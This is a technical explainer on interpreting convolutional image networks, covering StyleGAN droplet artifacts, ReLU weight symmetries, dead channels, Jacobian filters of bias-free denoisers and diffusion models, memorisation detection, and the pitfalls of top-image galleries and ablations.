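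Two observations support this. The droplets disappeared completely when the researchers removed the normalisation, which shows that the droplets depend on it. The rare images without a droplet, perhaps one in a thousand, were badly corrupted, which shows that the later layers depend on the droplets. In one example, the droplet fails to form at 128 by 128 pixels and the facial features come out too strong. The next resolution overshoots, and several stray droplets follow. Erasing a droplet just before a normalisation layer in an otherwise normal image would test the explanation more directly.

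Simply removing normalisation would have given up some control over the images, so Karras and colleagues replaced it with a correction to the weights. If s is the scale that the code sets for an input channel, the new weights for each output channel are

w″ = s·w / √(Σ(s·w)² + ε)

with the sum running over all the output channel's weights. This gives the output a standard deviation of 1 if the inputs are independent and have a standard deviation of 1 themselves. It relies on what the inputs should be like on average and never measures the actual map, so a spike can no longer weaken the rest. With a single input channel, [−1, 0, 1] becomes [−0.71, 0, 0.71], and steps of h and 10h give 0.71h and 7.1h whether or not the other is present.

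The droplets disappeared, but a standard quality score for faces (lower is better) only fell from 4.40 to 4.39. This score would therefore not have revealed the problem.

Instance normalisation alone may not be enough to cause droplets. *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021) attributes them to response strengths that escalate selectively because of StyleGAN's design, and notes that a style-transfer network with the same type of normalisation doesn't have them. *Separating Content and Style for Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2021) also describes droplets in a network that takes images as input, and its solution is to keep the scale and shift between 0 and 1. A bright spot at the same place in every channel is therefore a reason to check the normalisation before naming a detector.

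### Rescaling and reordering channels

Folding removes one arbitrary factor from the size of a kernel, but the one that affected the liver U-Net's slices remains, even in networks without normalisation. Making a channel's kernel and bias larger and the next layer's slices for it smaller by the same factor leaves the output unchanged because, for any positive number a,

ReLU(a·z) = a·ReLU(z)

For example, the kernel [−1, 0, 1] gives 0.6 for a rise of 0.6, and a next-layer weight of 0.5 turns this into 0.3. The kernel [−10, 0, 10] gives 6 for the same rise, and a weight of 0.05 turns this into 0.3 as well. In a U-Net, a skip connection may also feed an encoder channel to a decoder block, and the decoder kernel slices that read this channel then need the same tenfold reduction.

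Reordering a layer's channels also leaves the network's function unchanged, provided the next layer's slices are reordered to match. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys such changes. A layer with 64 channels has 64!, or about 10⁸⁹, equivalent orders, so channel 17 in one training run has no particular connection to channel 17 in another. Comparing two runs requires first matching their channels by their kernels or responses.

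Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) proved in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* that, for common ReLU networks without normalisation layers, including convolutional ones, any sufficiently smooth rule for changing the weights that preserves the function for every possible setting of the weights must be a combination of positive rescaling and reordering. Blocks that add their input to their output allow less freedom, because the channels being added must keep matching scales and order.

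In individual networks, the weights can sometimes change in more ways than the general rule allows without changing the output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) adds units with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, which have no effect on the output. In a convolutional network, a channel added this way could have a large, perfectly shaped edge kernel. The paper also changes first-layer weights in directions that never occur in the input data, which leaves the output for those data unchanged. The heat-flow runs with still walls left some directions undetermined in the same way.

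A kernel's size is therefore not a measure of its importance. Multiplying the size of a channel's folded kernel by the size of the next layer's folded slices for that channel gives a better rough figure, because the rescaling cancels. Weight decay also makes kernel sizes somewhat more comparable in networks without normalisation, since, as Deng and colleagues note, it favours a balance between a channel's incoming and outgoing weights. Neither approach accounts for how often the channel is active or whether another channel cancels it, so ablation remains the better test.

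### Missing falls and silent channels

After ReLU, the map of [−1, 0, 1] shows rises but no falls. The network may still detect falls with another kernel. *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units* (2016) found that nearly every first-layer kernel in AlexNet has a partner with roughly the opposite weights, and that these pairs become less common in deeper layers. The paper proposes that early layers learn pairs to keep the information that ReLU would otherwise remove.

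What the pair detects depends on how the next layer combines it. If r is the raw response of one kernel and −r that of its partner, then

ReLU(r) − ReLU(−r) = r

ReLU(r) + ReLU(−r) = |r|

When two kernels detect the same edge in opposite directions, the next layer can subtract their ReLU outputs to recover the signed difference in brightness, or add them to get the strength of the edge regardless of its direction. The two kernels look the same in both cases. Ablating one kernel would remove only half of the edges, which could make its channel seem less important to edge detection than the pair is. A map displayed before ReLU shows both directions, but it also shows negative values that the next layer never receives, so it is best to display the map both before and after ReLU.

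If the shift is low enough, ReLU sets the whole map to zero. *How Does BN Increase Collapsed Neural Network Filters?* (2020) uses the probability that γ·x̂ + β is positive, where γ is the scale, β is the shift, and x̂ is the response after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. In the first example, the scale is 0.2 and the shift is −0.5, so x̂ must exceed 2.5. If x̂ follows a normal distribution, that happens at 0.6% of positions. With a shift of −1, x̂ must exceed 5, which happens at about one in 3.5 million positions. Edge responses in photographs have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so the true shares would probably be higher.

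Some channels never fire. *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) found such channels in networks with batch normalisation and ReLU. In one classifier trained on small photographs, 70–80% of the kernels could be removed. The inactive channels did not appear without weight decay or a similar penalty. *How Does Fourier Analysis Network Work?* (2025) seems to conflict with this. Without batch normalisation, up to 34% of the units in its convolution layers and 75% in one later layer were dead. Adding batch normalisation substantially reduced these figures.

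The findings are compatible. Batch normalisation centres a channel's responses, so they are less likely to all be negative, but the learned scale and shift can still silence the channel if the penalty on the weights outweighs the benefit of keeping it active. Horwath and colleagues suspected dead channels when their U-Net did badly on 1024-pixel images. Batch normalisation helped, but this doesn't show that dead channels were the cause, because it also evens out response strengths.

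Whether a channel is silent also depends on the images. In the classifiers that *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) examines, between 51% and 79% of the units in one late layer were dead for some classes of image and active for others. This supports checking a channel on the whole dataset before calling it useless, as with the blank maps in Françani's yeast network.

The learned scale is also an unreliable shortcut. A channel with a scale of zero and a positive shift has the same positive value everywhere, so it acts as an extra bias for the next layer. *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm* (2020) points out that some residual blocks add their input after the last normalisation layer but before ReLU. In those blocks, a channel whose scale and shift are both zero can still have a detailed response map, but all the detail comes from the block's input, not the kernel.

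## Denoisers read as a different filter at every pixel

A kernel's effect depends on the rest of the network, so some researchers work out what all the layers together did to one particular image. In a network made of convolutions and ReLUs, each output pixel is exactly a weighted sum of input pixels plus a constant. The weights form a filter that one can display as an image, and the filter usually differs from one output pixel to the next.

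### From layers to one matrix

Write the input image as a list of pixel values y. A convolution multiplies this list by a large matrix W and adds biases b. ReLU then multiplies the result by a mask R of ones and zeros, as in the turbulence networks. A network with two convolutions and one ReLU computes

f(y) = W₂·R·(W₁·y + b₁) + b₂

The mask depends on the image, but once the image is given, the mask is fixed. Multiplying out gives

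f(y) = A·y + c, with A = W₂·R·W₁ and c = W₂·R·b₁ + b₂

More layers only add more factors. Row i of A holds the weights that produced output pixel i, and column j shows which output pixels input pixel j affected. A is also the network's Jacobian, the table of how much each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes slightly. Standard deep-learning software can therefore compute a row as the gradient of one output pixel.

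A network with two ReLU units shows how the filter can change. It denoises a pixel p with the help of one neighbour q:

output = p + ½·ReLU(q − p) − ½·ReLU(q − p − 2)

| p, q | Active units | Weights of p and q | Constant | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8 | Neither | 1, 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 10, 11 | First | ½, ½ | 0 | 10.5 |
| 10, 13 | Both | 1, 0 | 1 | 11 |

The network averages the pixel with a slightly brighter neighbour, but ignores changes in a much brighter one, which may lie across an edge. When q rises past 12, the filter switches from averaging to copying, although the stored weights stay the same and the output doesn't jump. The first and last rows have the same filter but different outputs, so a picture of the filter is incomplete without the constant.

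### Removing the constants

Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, measured the constant in DnCNN, a denoiser with 20 convolution layers. At the noise levels used in training, the constant was small and the filters did most of the denoising. At noise levels above that range, the constant grew sharply and the network removed much less noise than it should have.

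They then trained networks without any additive constants, including those in batch normalisation. In such a "bias-free" network c is zero, so f(y) = A·y exactly. Multiplying the image by a positive number a changes no signs inside the network, so the masks and A stay the same and

f(a·y) = a·f(y)

The two-unit network breaks this rule because its threshold is fixed at 2. It turns 10, 13 into 11, but the tripled input 30, 39 into 31 instead of 33. Replacing the second unit with ReLU(q − 1.2p) makes the threshold 20% of p. The outputs are then 11 and 33, and for both pairs the filter has weights of 1.1 on p and 0 on q, with no constant. A bias-free network can still switch between filters, but only according to the relative sizes of pixel values.

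Mohan and colleagues trained an ordinary DnCNN and a bias-free one on noise with a standard deviation σ of at most 10, for pixel values from 0 to 255. At σ = 90 the ordinary network did badly, while the bias-free one performed about as well as the best denoisers. They saw the same difference in a U-Net and two other designs.

The scaling rule probably explains part of this. For a bias-free network, denoising a photograph at σ = 90 is the same task as denoising a copy at σ = 10 with a ninth of the brightness and contrast. Training photographs contain many faint, low-contrast patches, so the network has trained on similar inputs. Mohan and colleagues say that their observations do not fully explain the generalisation. It also has limits, since removing the constants did not help networks handle new amounts of blur in early tests on blurred images.

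*Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (Markou, 2026) reports PSNR scores for a modern bias-free U-Net with 0.82 million weights, trained on noise up to about σ = 64. PSNR rises by 10 decibels when the squared error falls tenfold.

| σ | PSNR after denoising |
|---|---|
| 5 | 40.9 dB |
| 65 | 28.9 dB |
| 150 | 22.8 dB |
| 200 | 20.0 dB |

At σ = 200, three times the highest training noise, the noisy images scored only 7.4 dB, so the network still cut the squared error by a factor of about 18. Markou did not train a matching network with biases, so the evidence that removing biases matters comes from Mohan and colleagues' comparison.

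### Flat areas, edges and singular values

Mohan and colleagues displayed the filters for selected pixels at several noise levels. In flat areas the filters average over a wide neighbourhood. Near an edge they mostly use pixels on the same side. A few weights are negative, but each filter's weights sum to one, so it preserves average brightness. Removing the constants doesn't enforce this, since a network without them could still have weights of 1.1 and 0, which sum to 1.1. The networks learned it from the data.

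The filters widen as the noise increases. This is useful because averaging nine equally noisy pixels cuts the noise to a third, while averaging 25 cuts it to a fifth. The Wiener filter, a classical denoiser, also widens with noise, but it has the same shape everywhere in the image, whereas the network's filters widen only up to the surrounding edges.

A's singular values measure how strongly it passes different patterns. For ten photographs at σ = 50, most of these values were close to zero, so the network discarded most patterns. The patterns it kept resembled features of the clean image, and those it discarded looked like noise. Mohan and colleagues used the sum of the squared singular values, d, as an effective count of the patterns kept. For images of 40 by 40 pixels, where a network that kept everything would have a d of 1,600, d was roughly proportional to 1/σ.

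If we treat A as fixed, the noise that gets through has a total variance of σ²·d. Since d is proportional to 1/σ, doubling σ should double the squared error instead of quadrupling it, and the measured scores fit this prediction. The calculation leaves out the image detail that A removes, and A is not fixed in practice, because the noise affects which ReLUs are active.

### Super-resolution and other networks

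Navarrete Michelini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A Tour of Convolutional Networks Guided by Linear Interpreters*, extracted such filters from much larger networks. Storing every ReLU mask of EDSR, a super-resolution network, would have taken 4,147 gigabytes. Instead, they sent a second image through the network alongside the first and, at each nonlinearity, applied the first image's mask to both. If the second image is all black, the output is the constant c. If it has a single bright pixel, subtracting c from the output gives one column of A.

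They compared three ways of enlarging an image:

- **Bicubic interpolation** uses the same weights everywhere, as it should.
- **A four-layer network** changes its filters at edges and textures, but they don't clearly follow the shapes in the image.
- **EDSR**, which gives clearly better images, has filters that follow those shapes so closely that a viewer can often guess the location from the filter alone.

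This comparison relied on inspecting the filters by eye and did not measure how closely they followed the image. It still shows a difference that first-layer kernels could not, because those are the same at every position.

Each singular value of EDSR's matrix has a pair of patterns, one in the small input image and one in the enlarged output. The strongest input patterns were small patches of fine stripes, much like Gabor filters, and the matching outputs were recognisable parts of the picture, such as an eye or a nose. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues compare these patterns to the responses of cells in the visual cortex. But the patterns come from the matrix for one image, so they do not show that EDSR has Gabor-like kernels in any layer.

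The constants were small in the super-resolution networks but large in classifiers. Averaged over 100 photographs, the constant supplied 78.5% of the winning class's score in AlexNet and 95.0% in DenseNet-161, a later and more accurate network. A picture of the filter explains little of such a score. A large constant doesn't mean that the network ignored the input image, because the image determines the ReLU masks, and these determine which biases reach the output.

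### What a filter picture leaves out

This kind of filter avoids several problems with kernel pictures. It includes the effects of every layer, skip connection and nonlinearity, so the reader doesn't have to guess how 64 slices add up. Rescaling or reordering the hidden channels changes the kernels but leaves A unchanged.

But A is a product of many matrices, and different sets of matrices can give the same product. A filter that averages along an edge could result from oriented kernels in the first layer or from small adjustments in all 20 layers. Ablating a channel can help distinguish these cases by showing whether the filter still follows the edge without it.

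*Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models* (2026) studies a model that represents images with a dictionary of patterns, and splits its Jacobian into a series of terms. The first term contains the direct effect of each active pattern, the second contains its effect on other active patterns through one connection, and later terms contain its effects through longer chains of connections. Each part of the filter can then be traced to known units and connections, which simply calculating the Jacobian of a U-Net doesn't allow.

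The filter for one pixel also may not apply anywhere else. Mohan and colleagues call their interpretations "very local" because small changes to the image switch ReLUs on or off. A few hand-picked pixels can therefore mislead, as can a few hand-picked response maps. Adding fresh noise to the same clean photograph and recalculating the filters would show which of their features depend on the photograph and which on one sample of noise.

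### When normalisation depends on the image

Batch normalisation with stored averages causes no difficulty, because it folds into the weights and biases. Instance normalisation is harder to handle because it calculates the mean and standard deviation from the image itself. One can either freeze these two numbers or let them vary when calculating the derivative. The two choices give different matrices, unlike in a network with only convolutions and ReLUs, where freezing and differentiating give the same matrix.

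In the previous section's row of 100 responses with a single edge of height h, the normalised value at the edge is 7.0 for any h. Freezing the mean and standard deviation gives a weight of 1/(0.14h) at the edge and a constant of −0.14, so the output is 7.14 − 0.14 = 7.0. But the size of that weight depends on the other 99 responses, which can't be seen from the weight alone. The derivative with the mean and standard deviation allowed to vary includes their influence, but multiplying it by the row gives zero instead of 7.0, because doubling the whole row leaves the output unchanged.

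Navarrete Michelini and colleagues froze the means and standard deviations when they studied CycleGAN, a network used for tasks such as turning photographs into paintings. In one example, filters all over the picture drew on the same area near the top, as if the network were copying its texture. They attribute CycleGAN's long-range filters to instance normalisation. That does not fit their method, because frozen means and standard deviations cannot carry anything from one pixel to another, so any distant weights in the frozen matrix must have come through the convolutions.

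Many recent networks use layer normalisation, which also calculates its statistics from the current input. Markou reports that one such layer breaks the scaling rule. In his bias-free U-Net, the relative difference between f(a·y) and a·f(y) was below 0.0001, but with layer normalisation it rose to about 0.9.

Saied and Fleuret (2026), in *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*, found a way to restore the rule without changing the network's layers. They subtract the image's mean μ, divide by its standard deviation s, run any network g, and then undo both steps:

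f(y) = s·g((y − μ)/s) + μ

Multiplying the image by a positive number now multiplies the output by the same number, and adding a constant to every pixel adds the same constant to the output. The bias-free version of the two-unit network fails the second condition. It turns 10, 13 into 11, so it should turn 20, 23 into 21, but it gives 21.5. When both conditions hold, the Jacobian times the image equals the output, and each filter's weights sum to one.

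Saied and Fleuret applied this to SwinIR, a transformer, which combines pixels using weights it calculates from the image. When trained at σ = 25 and tested at σ = 5, the original network had diffuse filters and blurred the image, while the wrapped version's filters followed edges. At the training noise level, the wrapper lowered denoising quality only slightly. For DnCNN at σ = 25, the score on a standard test set fell from 30.50 to 30.43 dB.

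Multiplying the Jacobian of a wrapped transformer by the input image gives the output, but other matrices can give the same output. For example, freezing the weights that the transformer calculates from the image would give a different filter, usually with an added constant. The Jacobian's filter also changes continuously with the image, whereas a ReLU network's filter stays the same until a unit switches on or off.

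### What the filters should look like in theory

Much of the recent work concerns diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from pure noise and denoising it in many small steps. It draws on a formula for the ideal denoiser, the one with the lowest average squared error:

A = Cov(x | y) / σ²

Here x is the unknown clean image, and the covariance is taken over all clean images that could have produced the noisy image y. The weight of pixel j in the filter for pixel i is therefore proportional to how much their clean values vary together, given y. Two pixels on the same wall probably have the same brightness, so each gets a positive weight in the other's filter. If an edge separates two pixels, the value of one may be little help in predicting the other, so the weight should be close to zero.

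*Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) works out the case where clean images follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance S. The formula becomes A = S·(S + σ²·I)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. It no longer contains y, so every image gets the same filters. A pattern with variance 100 keeps 80% of its strength at σ = 5 and 20% at σ = 20. Filters that adapt to edges are therefore useful only because photographs are not Gaussian.

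A covariance matrix is symmetric, so pixel j should have the same weight in the filter for pixel i as i has in the filter for j. Mohan and colleagues found that the input and output patterns with large singular values nearly matched, and concluded that their Jacobians were approximately symmetric. But Markou measured the whole matrix, dividing the size of A − Aᵀ (the matrix minus its mirror image across the diagonal) by the size of A, and got 0.93. This ratio is 0 for a symmetric matrix and, if size means the square root of the summed squares of the entries, about 1.41 for a large matrix of independent random numbers.

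The two findings may be compatible, because the networks differ and Mohan and colleagues compared only the strong patterns. Markou's result comes from a single trained network, but it shows that one cannot assume symmetry, so a published filter picture should be labeled as a row or a column. *Jacobian-Aware Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems* (2025) describes how to measure departures from the ideal in diffusion models whose full matrix is too large to write out.

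In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) tested whether the filters depend only on the images. They looked at the eigenvectors of A, which are the patterns that A multiplies by a number but otherwise leaves unchanged. For faces, these were waves that ran along contours and across smooth areas. They then trained a U-Net on pictures of disks that varied in only five ways: horizontal position, vertical position, size, disk brightness and background brightness. At low noise, an ideal denoiser would keep five patterns and discard the rest. The network kept those five, but it also kept some waves along the disk's outline and in the background, and it kept more of these extra patterns as the noise fell. Structure in a filter can therefore come from the network's own tendencies as well as from the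 images.

### Testing the filters of diffusion models

Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, 2024) measured the size of the filters in models trained on 32-by-32-pixel photographs, averaging the absolute weights over 1,000 noisy images. Half the total weight lay within a 3-by-3-pixel patch at a very low noise level, and within a 13-by-13-pixel patch at a level a thousand times higher. This average hides the shape and sign of individual filters, but it shows that locality is not limited to a few selected pixels. U-Nets and transformers gave consistent results, so convolution alone does not explain the locality.

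A denoiser that minimised the training error perfectly would compare the whole noisy image with every training image, and could generate only copies of them. Niedoba and colleagues also used their finding to predict the networks' outputs, building a denoiser that compares small patches instead and needs no training. Its outputs were closer to the networks' outputs than the perfect denoiser's were. This is good evidence that local filtering is a large part of how these models generalise.

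Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, compared three diffusion models whose denoising errors were almost the same. The Jacobians of the models that generated better images had larger top eigenvalues, meaning that these models' outputs responded more strongly to certain small changes in the noisy input. The researchers then changed the training of a small model to increase these eigenvalues. Its score on FID, which compares generated images with real ones (lower is better), improved from 59.8 to 54.4. When they also weakened the model's response to random changes, the score improved to 52.4. This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison between models that the Jacobian affects image quality, though the new training method may have helped in other ways too.

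The sum of a filter's weights can reveal copied training data. If a model has memorised part of an image, it reproduces that part from its parameters and largely ignores the noisy input. The filter's weights sum to 0 for a fully memorised pixel and to 1 for a pixel that the model estimates by averaging 100 neighbours. The centre weight alone is not a reliable sign of memorisation, because it is 0 in the first case and only 0.01 in the second.

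Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *JaRS*, calculated full Jacobians for two models. One was a transformer they had trained on faces, after pasting a watermark into 10% of the training pictures and duplicating 20 others. The other was the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4, which denoises a compressed version of the image, so its filters act on compressed values instead of pixels. On new content, the face model's filters were small local averages. The table gives the median sums.

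| Model | New content | Memorised region | Whole image memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face model | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.54 to 0.58 |

A sum of 0.41 means that slightly brightening the whole input brightens the output by only 41% as much. In the face model, a random watermark pixel had a lower sum than a random pixel from an ordinary image 99.8% of the time. Mahajan and colleagues had added the watermark themselves, so they knew which pixels it covered. The sums can be found without the full matrix by slightly brightening and darkening each input channel and comparing the outputs.

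A low sum can also occur without copying. The method works only at intermediate noise levels, because at very high noise even a denoiser that isn't copying has to ignore most of its input. Plain studio backgrounds in new images can also have low sums, since the model can predict them with high certainty without having copied them. To avoid false alarms, Mahajan and colleagues first use an earlier denoising step to decide whether an image contains any memorised content, and only then use the sums to locate it.

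## Denoising U-Nets: what the middle and later blocks respond to

A filter computed for one output pixel combines the effects of every layer, so it does not show what any single block contributes. Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025) studied the blocks of a denoising U-Net separately in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser* (another version is titled *Unconditional CNN denoisers contain sparse semantic representation of images*). They trained the network to remove noise from about 1.2 million 64×64-pixel photographs, without labels or captions. Even so, some channels in its middle block, between the encoder and the decoder, seem to respond to lattices, dog faces or a bird on a branch.

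| Block | Channels | Size of each map | Receptive field at the end of the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| First encoder block | 64 | 64 by 64 | 5 pixels |
| Second encoder block | 128 | 32 by 32 | 14 pixels |
| Third encoder block | 256 | 16 by 16 | 32 pixels |
| Middle block | 512 | 8 by 8 | 84 pixels |

The decoder blocks have 256, 128 and 64 channels. The receptive fields only limit what these channels could respond to, so the experiments test their actual responses.

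### Few channels active at a time

To compare images, Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli reduced each response map to its spatial average:

φ_c = (1/N) · Σ_p h_c(p)

Here h_c(p) is the response of channel c at position p, and N is the number of positions, which is 64 in the middle block. A response of 6.4 at one position and 0 elsewhere gives an average of 0.1, and so does a response of 0.1 at all 64 positions. The average therefore measures how strongly a channel responds overall, but not where it responds or how localised the response is. The 512 averages replace the 12,288 values of the colour photograph.

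The participation ratio estimates how many channels share the activity:

P = (Σ_c φ_c)² / Σ_c φ_c²

| Averages of four channels | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
| 10, 1, 1, 1 | 1.6 |

In the last row all four channels are active, but the ratio is low because one of them dominates. Dividing the ratio by the number of channels makes blocks of different sizes comparable.

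Activity was concentrated in a smaller share of the channels in the middle and decoder blocks than in the encoder. In the middle block, a typical image activated about 20% to 30% of the 512 channels, or roughly 100 to 150. The averages in this block also changed least when the researchers varied the amount of noise, so they depend mainly on the underlying photograph.

The comparison between blocks is imperfect because the participation ratio depends on each channel's scale, which is partly arbitrary. Making the first channel in the second row five times stronger lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.4, even if the next layer's weights compensate for the change. Counting how many images activate each channel avoids this problem, provided each channel has its own threshold.

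Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli made such a count with about 50,000 images. They set each channel's threshold to its highest average on any image without added noise. A clean photograph has no noise to remove, so ideally all these averages would be zero, but only about a third of the channels came close. The usual way to extract response maps from a denoiser is to give it a clean photograph, but a channel that responds clearly to dog faces in noisy pictures might then show almost nothing.

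The count separated two kinds of channel:

- **Specialised channels** had negligible responses to most images and strong responses to a few. Different images activated different ones, and over the whole dataset every channel was used.
- **Common channels** responded to most images. Their averages were larger and more stable under noise, and they responded to a wider range of frequencies and orientations.

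For one photograph, the researchers identified the three specialised channels it activated most. The images that most strongly activated those channels showed people, repeating textures and left-right symmetry, and the photograph contained all three. The common channels are harder to interpret, but the researchers suggest that they represent shared properties such as brightness and the overall layout of a scene.

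### Rebuilding a picture from 512 numbers

A gallery of top images shows only what activates one channel most. Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli also tested what all 512 averages determine together. They started from pure noise and, at each step, matched the noisy picture's averages to those of a target photograph, then removed some of the noise. Repeating the procedure with different starting noise produced a set of pictures with the same averages.

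The averages may represent the features these pictures share, but they don't determine the features that differ between them. The pictures looked similar to the target, with large structures in the same places but fine details in different ones.

This experiment is better evidence than a gallery because it covers common and specialised channels together, at the strengths they have for a real photograph, instead of selecting each channel's strongest response. It also shows how changing the network's activity affects the output. After matching, a single pass through the network turned pure noise into a picture with the target's large structures. The same noise without matching gave a very different result, so the output depends on the information in the averages.

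The test does not establish what any one channel does. It also relies on the denoiser to fill in what the averages leave open with what is typical of photographs. If most pictures with a dog's head also have grass below it, the denoiser may add grass that the averages did not specify. One could test a channel by changing only its average in the target and seeing how the pictures change.

The researchers also checked whether distances between sets of averages are meaningful. For random pairs of photographs, they compared the squared distance between the two sets of averages with a measure of how much the two groups of reconstructed pictures differed. The ratio varied by a factor of at most 2.9. Photographs with similar averages also looked alike. The nearest neighbours of a butterfly were other butterflies, and those of a tray of food were other collections of similar objects.

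K-means clusters matched the general look of a scene better than the object in it. They grouped dogs by pose rather than breed, and cars by orientation rather than brand. Starting the algorithm from the centres of ImageNet's labelled classes produced similar groups, which is good evidence that the averages do not simply encode object classes.

The claim that the clusters are well separated is weaker. The researchers found that any two cluster centres were more than two standard deviations apart, measured along the line between them. But k-means can produce such a gap from a single cloud of points. If it cuts a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in half, the halves have means of −0.80 and 0.80 and standard deviations of 0.60, so their centres are 2.7 standard deviations apart. The labelled classes overlapped more, but unlike the clusters, they were not chosen to be compact. Running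 k-means on random points with the same overall mean and correlations would be a fairer comparison.

### How position gets into an average

Surprisingly, the reconstructed pictures kept large structures in place, even though an average discards position. If the network wrapped around at the edges and never shrank the image, moving an object would move its response without changing the average.

However, this network pads its images with zeros, which lets its kernels detect the image border. On a row of constant brightness 1, the kernel [−1, 1, 0] gives 1 at the left end, where the missing neighbour counts as zero, and 0 everywhere else. Later layers can spread this border signal inwards and combine it with a response to an object.

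| Row | Object on the left | Object on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Mark spread from the left edge | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Response to the object | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Sum minus 1, after ReLU | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Average | 0.17 | 0 |

The channel in the last two rows responds only to objects on the left, so its average shows where the object is. Every receptive field in the middle block is wider than the picture, so it extends past at least one edge, which makes this information available everywhere.

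A channel whose top images all show a bird on a branch may respond only when the bird is in a certain part of the picture. Moving the bird around on a plain background would test this. Retraining the network with wrap-around padding would show how much the layout of the reconstructed pictures depends on zero padding.

### What top images leave out

The names of the specialised channels still rest mainly on galleries of the images that excite them most. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, investigated how far one can trust a related method, which starts from noise and adjusts a synthetic image until it strongly excites a chosen unit. They first built a deliberately misleading unit into an image classifier. If x is the response of a doughnut unit and y that of a feather unit, the new unit computes

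max(0, x − k·z) + max(0, y + k·z − k)

where k is a large constant and z is the output of a small added network that recognises natural photographs. For photographs z is 1, and the unit returns y. For synthetic images z is 0, and it returns x. With k = 10, x = 6 and y = 2, the unit gives 2 for a photograph and 6 for a synthetic image. Its synthetic image therefore shows a doughnut, although in photographs the unit responds only to feathers. Replacing every unit in the classifier's last layer in this way lowered its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

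Few people would build such a unit, so Geirhos and colleagues also checked an ordinary classifier. They compared the activity caused by a synthetic image for a class, such as "cat", with the activity caused by real photographs of cats. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, the two differed about as much as the activity caused by photographs of unrelated classes. The synthetic image activated the right unit at the end, but mostly through different activity in the earlier layers. *LINE* (2026) likewise reports that methods for synthesizing such images often exploit artefacts and produce images that look like noise.

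These results apply only partly to the denoising U-Net. Its galleries contain real photographs, which Geirhos and colleagues say would pass their comparison of routes. But their theoretical objection still holds, because knowing where a function is highest, or where its ten highest values are, does not determine its values elsewhere. Two channels could share all their top images even if one also responded, slightly less strongly, to thousands of unrelated pictures.

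*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) labelled units in image classifiers, then sampled pictures from further down each unit's activation ranking. The labels fitted the top 0.1% of images fairly well, but many pictures in the top 1% and 5% showed concepts only loosely related to the label. For a set of 50,000 images, the top 0.1% is 50 pictures, which is more than most galleries show. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024), examples from the middle of the activation range revealed a bias that the researchers knew the model had learned, but the strongest examples did not.

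The remedy is fairly easy for the specialised channels because each responds to few images. If a channel exceeds its threshold for 500 of the 50,000 images, one can show a random sample of those 500 and report the share that contain a dog's face. One should also count how many dog faces in the dataset fail to activate the channel. The common channels respond to too many kinds of image for any gallery to describe them.

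The reconstructed pictures are also synthetic, but they are optimized to match the averages of a real photograph rather than to produce the highest possible response, so they are less likely to be extreme, unnatural inputs. Comparing the activity that a reconstruction and its target photograph cause in the other blocks would test whether the network processes them in the same way.

### Why ablations need random controls

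Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, used ablation to test a more specific reading. In some optical illusions, two patches of exactly the same colour look different to people because of their surroundings. Ranka and Chopra took 35 such pictures and looked for parts of denoising networks that also respond differently to the two patches. Their main network was a diffusion model with 113.7 million weights, trained on photographs of churches.

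For each picture and channel, they subtracted the average response in one patch from that in the other. For each channel, they then calculated an effect size, Cohen's d, by dividing the mean of the 35 differences by their standard deviation. They selected every channel whose d was at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

In one convolutional stage of the middle block, 140 of the 512 channels met this condition. If no channel really distinguished the patches and the differences were normally distributed, a d this large would occur by chance in about 0.6% of channels, or about three of the 512. The selection therefore found real differences, though the illusion may not be their cause.

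Ranka and Chopra set the 140 channels to zero and measured how much the difference between the patches shrank in the attention layer that follows, which combines information from all positions. It shrank by 43.8%. On its own, this figure says little, because removing more than a quarter of a stage's channels could disrupt almost any signal. They therefore repeated the ablation with 500 random sets of 140 channels:

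| Channels set to zero | Reduction in the difference |
|---|---|
| 140 selected channels | 43.8% |
| 500 random sets of 140, average | 4.7% |
| Middle 95% of the random sets | −21.4% to 28.2% |

A negative reduction means the difference grew. Fewer than one random set in 100 matched the selected channels. The spread is as important as the average because, with only one random set, Ranka and Chopra could have got a reduction of 25% and concluded that the selected channels were nothing special, or an increase of 20% and overstated how special they were.

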